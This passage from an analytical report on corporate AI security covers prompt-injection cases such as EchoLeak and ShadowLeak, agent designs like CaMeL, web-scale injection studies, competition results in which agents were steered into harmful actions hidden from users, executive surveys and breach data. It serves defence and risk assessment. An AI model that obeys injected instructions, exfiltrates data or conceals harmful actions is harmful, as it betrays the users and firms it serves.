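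Microsoft patched EchoLeak, but the patch only closed one route by which data could leave one product. It didn't make the model able to distinguish an employee's request from a stranger's. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly also added options that stop Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. Those options make Copilot less useful, since employees often want answers that draw on messages from customers and suppliers.

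Willison (2025) had already seen similar attacks in a dozen other products. They work when a system has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Researchers also demonstrated a related attack, ShadowLeak, on a ChatGPT research tool connected to a user's Gmail account. Meta has turned Willison's idea into a rule that an agent working without human approval should have at most two of the three properties. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete, because researchers have made attacks work with only two of the properties.

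### Designing agents around the weakness

Removing a permission is the simplest kind of protection by design. More elaborate designs let an agent keep some of its powers but prevent outside text from controlling them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs.

| Design | How it limits an attacker | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can do only what the developers thought of |
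| Plan, then execute | The model settles its list of actions before it reads any outside text | An attacker can still change details, such as the wording of a message |
| Map-reduce | A model with no powers reads each document separately and returns, for example, only "yes" or "no" | Many tasks don't divide up this way |
| Two models | One model reads outside text but can't act, and the other acts but never sees the text | The first model's draft may still contain an attacker's words |
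| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before any outside text arrives | The model has to write a program that works, and an attacker can still change the wording of a message |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | It protects mainly against instructions in the request itself |

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. With a "plan, then execute" design, the assistant first commits to two steps, reading the calendar and writing to the boss. Hidden text in a calendar invitation can't add a third step or another recipient, but it can still put false information in the message.

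Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, built a "code, then execute" system called CaMeL. The model writes a program for the task, and ordinary software runs it while tracking where each piece of information came from. If information from an untrusted source is about to go somewhere the rules forbid, the software stops it, whether or not the model has detected an attack.

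Such protection can make an agent much less useful. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with 15 freely available language models on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Without a defence, the agents completed 59.4% of the tasks when not under attack, and 16.7% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, 0.14% of attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 24.9% of the tasks. They also processed more than three times as much text per task, which raises the running cost.

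These figures probably exaggerate the loss of performance for a firm that uses a leading commercial model. Thirteen of the 15 models were small, and CaMeL often failed because the model couldn't write a working program, which happened 68% of the time with one model. Within one family, the larger models wrote working programs far more often, although the researchers found no clear trend across all 15. Their own system, CapLite, let no attack succeed and completed 28.1% of the tasks, but it doesn't try to stop an attacker from putting a false statement in the agent's final answer.

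Permission controls may not always help. *INFUSE* (2026) tested two and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. One of them, Progent, also made agents 64% to 75% less useful on three of the four models measured, but in Xu's experiments it cut the attackers' success rate from 16.7% to 4.9%. The other control in *INFUSE* borrowed CaMeL's central idea but covered only commands to the computer, so its failure is little evidence of how well CaMeL itself works.

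Part of the explanation may be that a list of permitted actions doesn't stop an attacker who wants to use one of those actions. Fogel says such lists have even made some attacks easier, because the firm had already approved the commands the attacker needed. Removing the power the attacker wants to use, as in the email example, avoids this problem.

*INFUSE* also conflicts with *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), which reports a test of 649 attacks that had worked against an ordinary agent. When the developers divided the work between one agent that read outside text and another that could act, only 0.31% of the attacks, or about two, succeeded. But they had chosen attacks that beat the old design, and an attacker who knew about the new design might do better.

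Defences against prompt injection reduce an assistant's usefulness much more for some tasks than for others. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that most couldn't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. An assistant that sends the same report to the same people every Friday can follow a fixed plan, but one that decides which customers deserve a refund has to read each complaint before it can choose what to do. A firm that wants the second kind will have to accept more risk or keep a person involved.

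### Prompt injection on the public web

By 2026, people were placing instructions for AI systems on real websites. In April, Google published the results of a search for such instructions in the Common Crawl archive. Much of what it found was harmless. Some website owners wanted chatbots to change their tone, and others wanted them to recommend a business or stay away. A small number of the instructions were meant to steal data or delete files, but most of these were crude and looked like experiments or pranks. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

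The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the count, so the rise could represent a handful of pages or thousands. Google says people used to consider these attacks "exotic and difficult". It expects them to become more common and sophisticated as AI agents become more valuable targets and help attackers work more cheaply.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives a more precise count. In about half of one month's archive, covering 1.2 billion web addresses, the researchers found injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight in every million. Website owners had written about four-fifths of the injections themselves, and many were defensive, such as attempts to identify AI visitors or stop them from using the content. The most common injection in the wider study, which also drew on two other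 sources, was an instruction for the model to produce random numbers.

The researchers then ran 5,200 tests, asking 13 models to summarise pages containing such instructions. Compliance was highest, at up to 8% of cases, when smaller models received pages reduced to plain text. When models received pages with their structure intact, they complied in 0.2% to 1.1% of cases.

Both studies relied on known phrases to find attacks, so they will have missed those with unusual wording. They also covered only the public web, whereas the EchoLeak email would have gone to a private inbox. The numbers are somewhat reassuring for a firm whose assistant reads only public pages, but they provide little evidence about an assistant that reads email.

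More recent reports suggest that criminals want to make money this way. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents. These reports are better evidence of intention than of losses, and a firm still has to weigh this risk against the risk of breaches through stolen passwords and access tokens.

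### Whether rising resistance makes the risk manageable

The models have become much harder to manipulate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models of 2025. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack usually counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. Contestants could see the agent's conversation with the user, which real attackers normally can't, and the researchers describe their results as an upper bound, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

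A low success rate per attempt can still add up over repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a different test, in which attackers could try repeatedly. The last column shows the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts if each had an independent 4.7% chance, calculated as 1 − (1 − 0.047)^n.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
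|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Repeated attempts helped the attackers a great deal, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some targets were much harder than others. A director who hears "4.7%" should therefore ask how many attempts the attackers were allowed.

Newer models resist prompt injection far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 tests of an agent using a web browser. In a more general test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with the previous model. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the rate falls to about zero when the company combines the model with its other defences, according to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*. Resistance improved again with the models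 covered in the September 2026 review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

These results support a reasonable argument that firms can manage prompt injection without a complete cure. Firms already give email accounts to employees whom criminals can deceive. If manipulating an assistant takes many attempts and phishing an employee takes few, most criminals will choose phishing. On this view, the lack of a perfect boundary between instructions and data matters no more than the fact that employees can be fooled.

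David C would accept part of this, since the NCSC advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of attacks. The disagreement is about how much power a firm can safely give to a model that almost always resists. Zero successful attacks in 129 tests is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the tests were a fair sample of future attacks. The tests may not be a fair sample, because attackers look for whatever the tests left out. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt their methods have bypassed defences for which the reported attack success rate was zero.

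Employees also differ from one another, while thousands of firms may use the same model. In the competition, some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. If a gang made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 firms and succeeded against 2% of them, it would get into 20. The gang could make a profit even though each firm's own risk was small.

Progress may not be steady either. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* on research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google trains its models to resist these attacks, but it also has users confirm some actions and enforces fixed rules that don't depend on the model's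 judgement.

A better model makes manipulation less likely, and fewer permissions limit the damage it can do, so a firm can use both. In the email example, suppose a new model cuts the chance of manipulation from 5% to 1%. Exposure falls from €100,000 to €20,000 if the assistant can send files, and from €2,000 to €400 if it can't. If the new model proves no better than the old one against next year's attacks, exposure returns to €100,000 for a firm that relied on the model alone, but to only €2,000 for a firm that also removed the permission.

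The better model strengthens the case for giving some powers back. A firm might let the assistant send files to addresses the employee has typed, and require confirmation before it sends anything else. It would be harder to justify letting it send anything to anyone again just because an adviser reported that the new model had passed every test.

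## Executive surveys of 2026 compared with reported breaches

Directors have to decide how much power to give an email assistant, and interviews with engineers reveal little about how directors would make that decision. Two large surveys published in 2026 get closer to the people in charge. The World Economic Forum asked chief executives which cyber risks concerned them most, and the consulting firm PwC asked business and technology leaders which threats they were least prepared for. AI came second in one list and first in the other. Breach reports for roughly the same period are mostly about unpatched software, compromised suppliers and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The surveys and the breach reports measured different things, so this mismatch doesn't show that executives are worrying about the wrong thing.

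### How chief executives ranked their worries

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) surveyed 804 people from 92 countries between 25 August and 1 October 2025, including 105 chief executives (CEOs) and 316 chief information security officers (CISOs). CEOs' top concern was fraud and phishing, followed by AI vulnerabilities and then flaws in ordinary software. AI had not been in their top three a year earlier. CISOs ranked ransomware first and supply-chain disruption second in both years.

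The phrase "AI vulnerabilities" is vague, so a CEO who chose it could have been thinking of evasion attacks, a chatbot with a weak password, or employees pasting contracts into ChatGPT. CEOs gave slightly more specific answers when the Forum asked which security issue related to generative AI concerned them most: 30% chose data leaks, 28% the "advancement of adversarial capabilities" and 15% the technical security of the AI systems.

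The CEOs who chose "adversarial capabilities" were worried about attackers who use AI rather than attacks on AI, since the World Economic Forum's examples are phishing, malware development and deepfakes. The 15% is the survey's closest measure of concern about attacks on AI, but it represents only about 16 people, some of whom may have had ordinary software flaws in mind.

CEOs of organisations that rated their own resilience as high ranked AI vulnerabilities first and ransomware fifth. CEOs of those that rated it "insufficient" ranked AI fourth and ransomware second. The Forum suggests that resilient organisations are more alert to new risks. That may be true, but a firm with well-tested backups also has less to fear from ransomware, so its CEO could rank AI higher without thinking attacks on AI any likelier than other CEOs do.

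Both groups were also very small. The highly resilient CEOs' percentages on other questions (52%, 48% and 41%) fit 14, 13 and 11 people out of 27, and the other group's percentages fit a total of 16. Either ranking could have changed if a few people had answered differently.

The Forum asked whether each cyber risk had increased, decreased or stayed the same, and 87% of all respondents said that AI vulnerabilities had increased. The Forum reports this as 87% having "identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk", but respondents didn't have to say how much any risk had grown. A rise from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 would count as an increase just as much as a rise from 10% to 30%.

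Press coverage was unclear about who had given which answers. Computer Weekly's *Business leaders see AI risks and fraud outpacing ransomware, says WEF* attributed the whole sample's answers about generative AI to senior executives, although about a third of the sample were academics, officials and others. It also opened by reporting that senior executives worried more about AI vulnerabilities than about ransomware. It mentions further down that security chiefs, the largest group of senior executives surveyed, ranked ransomware first.

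### What PwC's respondents felt unprepared for

PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders from 71 countries between May and July 2026. Half of the security leaders named attacks on AI systems as one of their biggest preparedness gaps, ahead of cloud-related threats (40%), breaches through third parties (34%) and ransomware (33%). When PwC asked security and risk leaders about particular attacks, adversarial attacks and data poisoning each got 52%, just behind autonomous botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which got 53%. These answers came mostly from specialists, so they are poor evidence of what CEOs think.

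Executives can feel unprepared for an attack without thinking it likely. A hospital that trains a model on its own scans may have no plan for data poisoning and little need for one. A firm may also feel ready for a common attack such as ransomware because it has practised its response. PwC's ranking could therefore largely reflect how new each threat is.

The percentages are also less striking than they look, because leaders were choosing their top five (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*). If a list contained ten attacks and everybody chose five at random, each attack would get about 50%. The gap between AI systems at 50% and ransomware at 33% is more informative than the near tie between botnets, adversarial attacks and poisoning.

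PwC lists adversarial attacks and poisoning as "AI-enabled attacks", although both target AI systems and an attacker can carry out either without using AI. Markovic describes the adversarial attacks on the list as subtle changes to what an AI system sees, which is evasion. PwC's question about spending did separate defending against AI-enabled attacks from securing AI itself. Securing against AI-enabled attacks influenced the priorities of 46% of respondents, and securing AI and autonomous agents influenced those of 45%. The top answer was data protection and trust, at 51%. A director who sees the 52% for poisoning under the wrong heading might buy a deepfake detector and assume it also protects against poisoning.

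Only 49% of organisations had fully implemented data classification, the process of identifying which data is sensitive. Classification also helps against attacks on AI. A firm that hasn't done it can't tell an email assistant which documents to avoid, and would struggle to say what an attacker might extract from a model trained on its records. The average company had fully implemented only three of the seven data-protection measures PwC asked about.

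The survey figures don't prove that firms are worrying about exotic attacks while neglecting the basics. The 52% and the 49% may describe different firms, and a security leader could name poisoning as a gap because the firm's data is disorganised. PwC's spending figures don't prove neglect either. Although 58% of security leaders ranked AI among their top budget priorities, much of the spending may go on using AI for defence, since half of them prioritised using it to detect threats.

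Both surveys involve companies that sell security services. Accenture worked with the World Economic Forum on its report, and the Forum lists Fortinet, IBM and Palo Alto Networks among the partners of its cybersecurity centre. PwC concludes that managed security services, which it sells, "have become essential". These ties are no reason to think that anyone invented the answers, but whoever runs a survey chooses the questions and the headline, and a company that sells protection benefits more from a headline about firms being "least prepared" than from one about attacks being unlikely.

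### Other surveys with different questions

In September 2026 the technology publisher O'Reilly asked 209 security professionals about AI risks. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 49% named data leaks through commercial AI tools as a main concern, while only 11% named prompt injection. Specialists seem far less troubled by attacks on AI in O'Reilly's survey than in PwC's. Prompt injection isn't the same as evasion or poisoning, but the wording of the survey questions probably explains much of the difference, since people can be unprepared for something that doesn't worry them.

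Mike Loukides of O'Reilly thinks 11% is too low because, in one study, about one résumé in a hundred contained hidden text aimed at AI systems. At that rate, a company with 5,000 applicants a year would receive about 50 such résumés. These are only attempts, though, and the usual result of a successful one might be an interview for an unsuitable candidate.

Concern did not follow experience in O'Reilly's survey either. In the past year, 55% of participants had encountered AI-generated phishing, but only a quarter counted it among their top concerns. Loukides suspects this is because phishing is familiar, since employees get training about it and filters catch much of it. If so, low concern may mean that people trust their defences, even against an attack they see often.

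Concern matched exposure more closely in a survey of more than 300 security professionals by Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu. Participants worried most about the data that flows through AI agents and the credentials agents use to access other systems (Zeltser, 2026, *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*). Those were also among the assets least likely to have dedicated protection. The worry makes sense because prompt injection enters through the data and does its damage using the agent's credentials.

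Palmer (2026), in *75% CISOs Fear Executives Don't Understand Cybersecurity Risks*, reports that 78% of more than 200 security chiefs surveyed in Europe said their top executives did not fully understand the risks. The survey came from MetaCompliance, which sells security training, and was about risks from employees' behaviour, such as falling for phishing. It is therefore not good evidence that executives misunderstand adversarial attacks.

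Spending plans may reveal more than rankings do. The Ponemon Institute, which carries out IBM's annual study of data breaches, asked breached organisations whether they would spend more on security as a result, and 64% said yes. When it went back to the same organisations in May 2026, 85% planned to spend more after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in a cyberattack, according to IBM (2026). News of the threat apparently led more organisations to plan an increase than their own breaches had.

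This fits the idea that people overreact to vivid news, but it could also be sensible. A firm may have already fixed the weakness that led to its breach, while a new kind of AI model could raise everyone's risk next year. Only 456 of the 602 organisations answered the follow-up, and those most interested in AI may have been most likely to reply. The news was also about AI-enabled attacks, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how directors respond to a demonstration of evasion.

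### Four breaches of AI products

In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined the chatbot that many McDonald's restaurants use to screen job applicants. They got into the system by guessing the password "123456" (Krebs on Security, 2025). They then found that the software didn't properly check whether users were entitled to the records they requested, a common web flaw that Communications of the ACM describes in its account of the case. Together, the two weaknesses exposed 64 million records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers, without any attack on the language model.

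Paradox.ai, which makes the chatbot, said that only the researchers had used the account and that they had viewed just five chats containing applicants' information. So 64 million records were accessible, but no criminal is known to have taken any. Nobody else had logged in to the account, which was for testing, since 2019. Paradox passed two security audits that year, but its annual security tests missed the account.

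Krebs on Security also found that malware had stolen the passwords of a Paradox developer, who had used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers. A buyer who asked Paradox only whether its model could resist prompt injection would not have learned about these password problems. The AI Incident Database's *McDonald's AI hiring tool's password '123456' exposed data of 64M applicants* (2025) records the case as an AI incident, so counts of AI incidents can include breaches caused by weak passwords.

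DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made a similar mistake when it left a database open to the internet without a password. The security company Wiz found the database in January 2025. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, which Wiz could read without tricking the model. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

In 2025 criminals stole customer data through Salesloft Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer records. They obtained the chatbot's access tokens, which let one program into another without a password, and used them to take data from the victims' accounts with Salesforce, a provider of sales software. Google, Cisco and the security company Zscaler were among those affected, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Juan Carlos Munera, 2026). The tokens were not protected well enough,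 and the attackers did not need to manipulate the chatbot's model. But giving the chatbot access to less data would have limited the damage, as it would in a prompt injection attack.

The older case is Clearview AI, one of Raff and colleagues' case studies. The facial-recognition company left its code and training data open to anyone. An ordinary safeguard had failed here too, and they mention no attack on the model itself.

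Four cases can't establish that ordinary failures are more common. Researchers can scan the internet for open databases and prove they found them with a screenshot, but an outsider would need a bank's own records to show that somebody had fooled its fraud model. Famous breaches will therefore tend to be ordinary ones, whatever the true proportion. Researchers also find flaws peculiar to AI in commercial products, such as EchoLeak.

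### What the breach reports count

IBM's 2026 study covered 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Attacks on AI models or applications accounted for 21% of the breaches, up from 13% a year earlier, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Because the study included only organisations that had been breached, the share of all companies with such an attack must be lower.

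Most of the leading causes were outside the model. The two most common were compromised applications, plug-ins or connections between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). IBM's researchers describe "basic enforcement gaps that don't even require attacker sophistication" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper controls on access to their AI. The figure needs a comparison, because such controls were rare anyway. Only 40% of the whole sample had them. Combining the percentages gives a rough idea of the difference:

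- Without access controls: 0.21 × 0.92 ÷ 0.60 = 32% had an AI-related breach
- With access controls: 0.21 × 0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 4% had an AI-related breach

The large gap between IBM's two percentages probably exaggerates the benefit of the controls. A firm that has just had a breach is more likely to say its controls were improper, and IBM may not have used the same definition for both percentages.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which covered 600 organisations, gives more detail about types of attack. The percentages below are shares of the organisations that had an AI-related incident, and respondents could name more than one type. The last column converts these percentages into approximate numbers of organisations.

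| Type of incident | Share | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | 30% | 23 |
| Model inversion | 24% | 19 |
| Evasion | 21% | 16 |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 |

These figures are the best evidence in the breach reports that adversarial attacks are already happening to ordinary companies, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that attackers only use stolen passwords. But organisations classified their own incidents, and the interview studies give reason to doubt that they all did so correctly. A respondent might, for example, describe any leak from a chatbot as model inversion. Only 23% of organisations with a breach involving an AI model did adversarial testing, and only 16% used AI security tools, so many would have had trouble telling types of attack apart.

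The costs may also mislead a director. One of the four headline figures on the landing page of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) is the $6 million average cost of a breach involving model inversion. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million. If inversion made up the same share of AI incidents as in 2025, the $6 million is an average of only about 30 breaches. It also doesn't measure how likely inversion is, so a board can't use it alone to calculate risk exposure.

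Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) summarises the other major report, a much larger analysis of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, and for the first time in 19 years stolen credentials were not the most common way in. Third parties were involved in 48% of breaches. Ransomware also appeared in 48%, according to Munera.

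According to Munera, Verizon's material on AI is about attackers who use AI and employees who leak data to it. Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 people or groups that had misused Claude models. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known example in existing malware. The report does not measure evasion, so an adviser can't use it to show that evasion is rare.

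According to the section on employees, use of unapproved AI tools had become the third most common way for staff to leak data accidentally. The CEOs in the Forum's survey who named data leaks as their main worry about generative AI were therefore worried about a common problem, even if the typical leak causes little harm.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

People who want to spend more on protecting models can plausibly object that adversarial attacks are common but go unnoticed. An altered payment looks like any other payment, and an attacker who extracts training data may send only ordinary questions. In IBM's 2025 study, 13% of organisations said their breach had involved an attack on AI, and another 8% weren't sure. The following year, the share reporting such an attack rose by the same 8 points, to 21%, so firms may have become better at recognising these attacks. The increase could equally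 reflect more attacks, or more companies using AI.

Breach reports can also miss adversarial attacks that the victim noticed. A thief who gets a payment past a fraud model may steal money but no data, and the bank will record a fraud. If hidden text gets a phishing email past an AI filter and an employee then gives away a password, analysts will probably record phishing. Some evasion attacks are therefore likely to be recorded as ordinary fraud or phishing, and an investigator would have to reopen the cases to find them.

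In IBM's 2025 study, about 2.7% of organisations reported evasion (21% of 13%), while 34% reported ransomware. Evasion could have been as common as ransomware only if victims noticed about one case in twelve. This assumes they noticed all the ransomware, which is reasonable because the attacker asks for money. One in twelve isn't absurd for an attack that few firms look for, but the breach data can't confirm it.

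Ordinary attacks often go unnoticed too. Companies' own security teams discovered only half of the breaches in IBM's 2025 study, and the companies learned of the rest from outsiders or the attackers. A board would need reason to think that adversarial attacks are harder to notice than ordinary ones before concluding that they are undercounted relative to them. Inversion is probably harder to notice than ransomware, but it is less clear that it is harder to notice than a thief who quietly copies files using a stolen password.

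The objection is also stronger for the frequency of attacks than for the losses they cause. A bank that loses €20 million will notice, even if it never learns how the thief fooled the model. Large losses can stay hidden if the thief takes information, since a company may lose a contract without finding out that a competitor had its prices. But a board can't set a budget based on the possibility of hidden attacks, because that possibility would justify spending €50,000 as easily as €5 million.

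Searching for attacks directly would help more than counting reported breaches. Researchers have found real attempts by reviewing a phishing detector's uncertain cases and by searching web archives for prompt injection. Most of these attempts were crude or harmless, and no breach report would have included them. Companies could search their own records in the same way, for example by having someone review a random sample of the payments a fraud model approved.

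### Whether CEOs or security chiefs judge the risks better

The table compares the Forum's rankings with the breach reports. Its percentages overlap, since one breach can involve several of these threats.

| Threat | CEOs | Security chiefs | Breach reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and phishing | 1st | Outside top three | Phishing began 16% of breaches (Verizon) |
| AI vulnerabilities | 2nd | Outside top three | Attack on AI in 21% of breaches (IBM) |
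| Flaws in ordinary software | 3rd | 3rd | Began 31% of breaches (Verizon) |
| Ransomware | Outside top three | 1st | In 48% of breaches (Verizon), 39% (IBM) |
| Supply-chain disruption | Outside top three | 2nd | Third party involved in 48% of breaches (Verizon) |

The security chiefs' ranking fits Verizon's figures well. They could not have copied it from the 2026 report, which came out more than seven months after the survey closed, although earlier editions had covered the same threats. The CEOs' ranking fits less well, because phishing began only 16% of the breaches. But Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, reports that phishing was the most common starting point for the fourth year running. Because these two large reports disagree about how breaches most often begin, neither can be the standard for judging the executives' rankings.

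Breach reports are an especially poor guide to fraud. An employee who pays a false invoice may cost the firm a lot of money without anyone breaking into a system or taking data. In the Forum's survey, 73% of respondents said they or someone they knew had been a victim of cyber-enabled fraud in the past year. CEOs may have ranked fraud first because such examples came easily to mind, or because they see losses that security chiefs don't deal with.

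CEOs and security chiefs may also have classified the same attack differently. A criminal can steal a password with a phishing email, use it to enter the network and then install ransomware. A CEO might file this under phishing and a security chief under ransomware. The theft through Salesloft Drift was both an attack on an AI product and a breach through a supplier, so a CEO could cite it as an AI vulnerability and a security chief as a supply-chain problem.

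People can rank their concerns by the size of a loss as well as its probability. In 2025 a ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for five weeks and caused £1.9 billion in damage, according to Munera. A security chief who had followed that case could sensibly put ransomware first even if phishing was far more frequent. The Forum suggests that CEOs concentrate on preventing financial losses and security chiefs on keeping operations running, which would produce different rankings even if both had the same facts.

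Security chiefs don't always favour familiar threats over exotic ones, either. In PwC's survey, they ranked exposure to quantum computing fourth among their concerns, while it came seventh among the threats that organisations felt least prepared for. The fear is that a future quantum computer could break today's encryption. Preparing early may be wise, because replacing encryption takes years.

People are well calibrated if things they consider 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Neither group in the Forum's survey gave probabilities, so the data can't show which is better calibrated. At most, the data support the claim that security chiefs' top concerns match Verizon's breach counts more closely than CEOs' do. That comparison is mostly between people at different firms, because at least 211 of the 316 security chiefs worked at firms whose CEO wasn't in the sample.

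Researchers could run a fairer test by questioning the CEO and security chief of the same firm separately. They could ask each for the probability that, within a year, an outsider would get the firm's AI assistant to disclose a confidential file, and the probability that an outsider would get the same file with a stolen password. They would then have to check what happened and search the firm's records for attacks it had missed. If one firm in a hundred suffered the first kind of attack each year, a sample of 500 firms would produce only about five cases a year, so the researchers would need a very large sample or several years of data.

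## Calculating when a more robust model is worth its cost

A chief executive who could estimate the probability of each kind of attack would still have to decide which defenses to buy, and a robust model is one option. Raff and colleagues wrote a formula for judging whether its protection is worth the extra training and the lost accuracy, and concluded that for most companies it isn't. The formula is sound, although the paper misprints two of its equations. The conclusion is less certain because it depends on numbers that few companies have.

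### The break-even formula

Suppose a bank's fraud model judges a large number of payments. The formula uses five quantities:

- *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy on payments that nobody has altered to fool it.
- *p* is the share of all predictions that are attacks.
- *z* is the accuracy the bank loses by switching to the robust model.
- *cₙ* is the cost of an ordinary error.
- *cₐ* is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.

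Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model. Their equation lets the robust model misjudge an attack only as often as it misjudges anything else, which is 1 − A + z of the time. The average cost of errors per prediction is then:

Ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

Robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Subtracting one from the other shows what the bank gains and loses. The robust model saves cₐp(A − z) on attacks and adds cₙ(1 − p)z in ordinary errors. The bank breaks even when these are equal. If *k* is the cost of an attack error divided by the cost of an ordinary one, the largest loss of accuracy the bank should accept is:

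z = pkA ÷ (1 − p + pk)

When both kinds of error cost the same, *k* is 1 and the equation simplifies to z = pA. The table gives three cases for an ordinary model that is 95% accurate.

| Share of predictions that are attacks | Cost of an attack error compared with an ordinary one | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Equal | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 100 times | 47.7 points |
| 0.01% | 100 times | 0.94 points |

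If 1% of payments are attacks and a successful attack costs the bank the same as an ordinary error, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth buying. If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the bank could accept a robust model that is right less than half the time. Random guessing would then lose the bank even less money, since it is right half the time and thieves can't fool it. In that case the bank should change how it approves payments, because a better model won't solve the problem. If attacks were also a hundred times rarer, the required accuracy would return to about 94%. An adviser who knows how much an attack costs but not how common attacks are can't say whether the bank should buy the robust model.

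As printed, the second equation leaves out a *z*, and the third, which adds training costs, has a minus sign where there should be a plus. These look like copying errors, because the results stated after them are correct. A more important mistake is in the text, where Raff and colleagues write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. Their formula implies the opposite, because the saving on attacks, cₐp(A − z), grows as *A* grows.

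### How much accuracy a robust model loses

Researchers can measure the loss of accuracy, unlike the share of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the set of images and the kind of alteration the model had to resist. Just over half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

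All of these losses are too big for the bank in the top and bottom rows of the table, but well within what the bank in the middle row could accept. The largest group of models, which sort small pictures into ten categories, lost an average of 7.6 points of accuracy. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its predictions, that loss would be worth accepting if an error caused by an attack cost at least about nine times as much as an ordinary error. If attacks made up only 0.01% of predictions, an attack error would have to cost about 870 times as much.

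Results for images may not carry over to a bank's fraud model, which uses rows of figures. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested five neural network designs on credit applications, using both ordinary training and training to resist attack.

| Design | Ordinary accuracy, before and after robust training | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% |
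| RLN | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% → 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |

Two designs became more accurate with robust training, so protection seems to have required no sacrifice in accuracy. Robust training ruined two others, whose scores fell to zero. Those zeros are a reason to be cautious about the good results too. The applications were split 80 to 20 between two classes, so even a model that always gave the same answer should have been right at least 20% of the time. The scores probably cover only one class, in which case a higher score could come with more mistakes on the other.

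Many firms use decision trees for this kind of data, and *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that robust models typically lose accuracy and take longer to train. A bank can decide whether a robust model is worth using by training one alongside a standard model on its own records and comparing their mistakes.

### Training costs and attacks that still succeed

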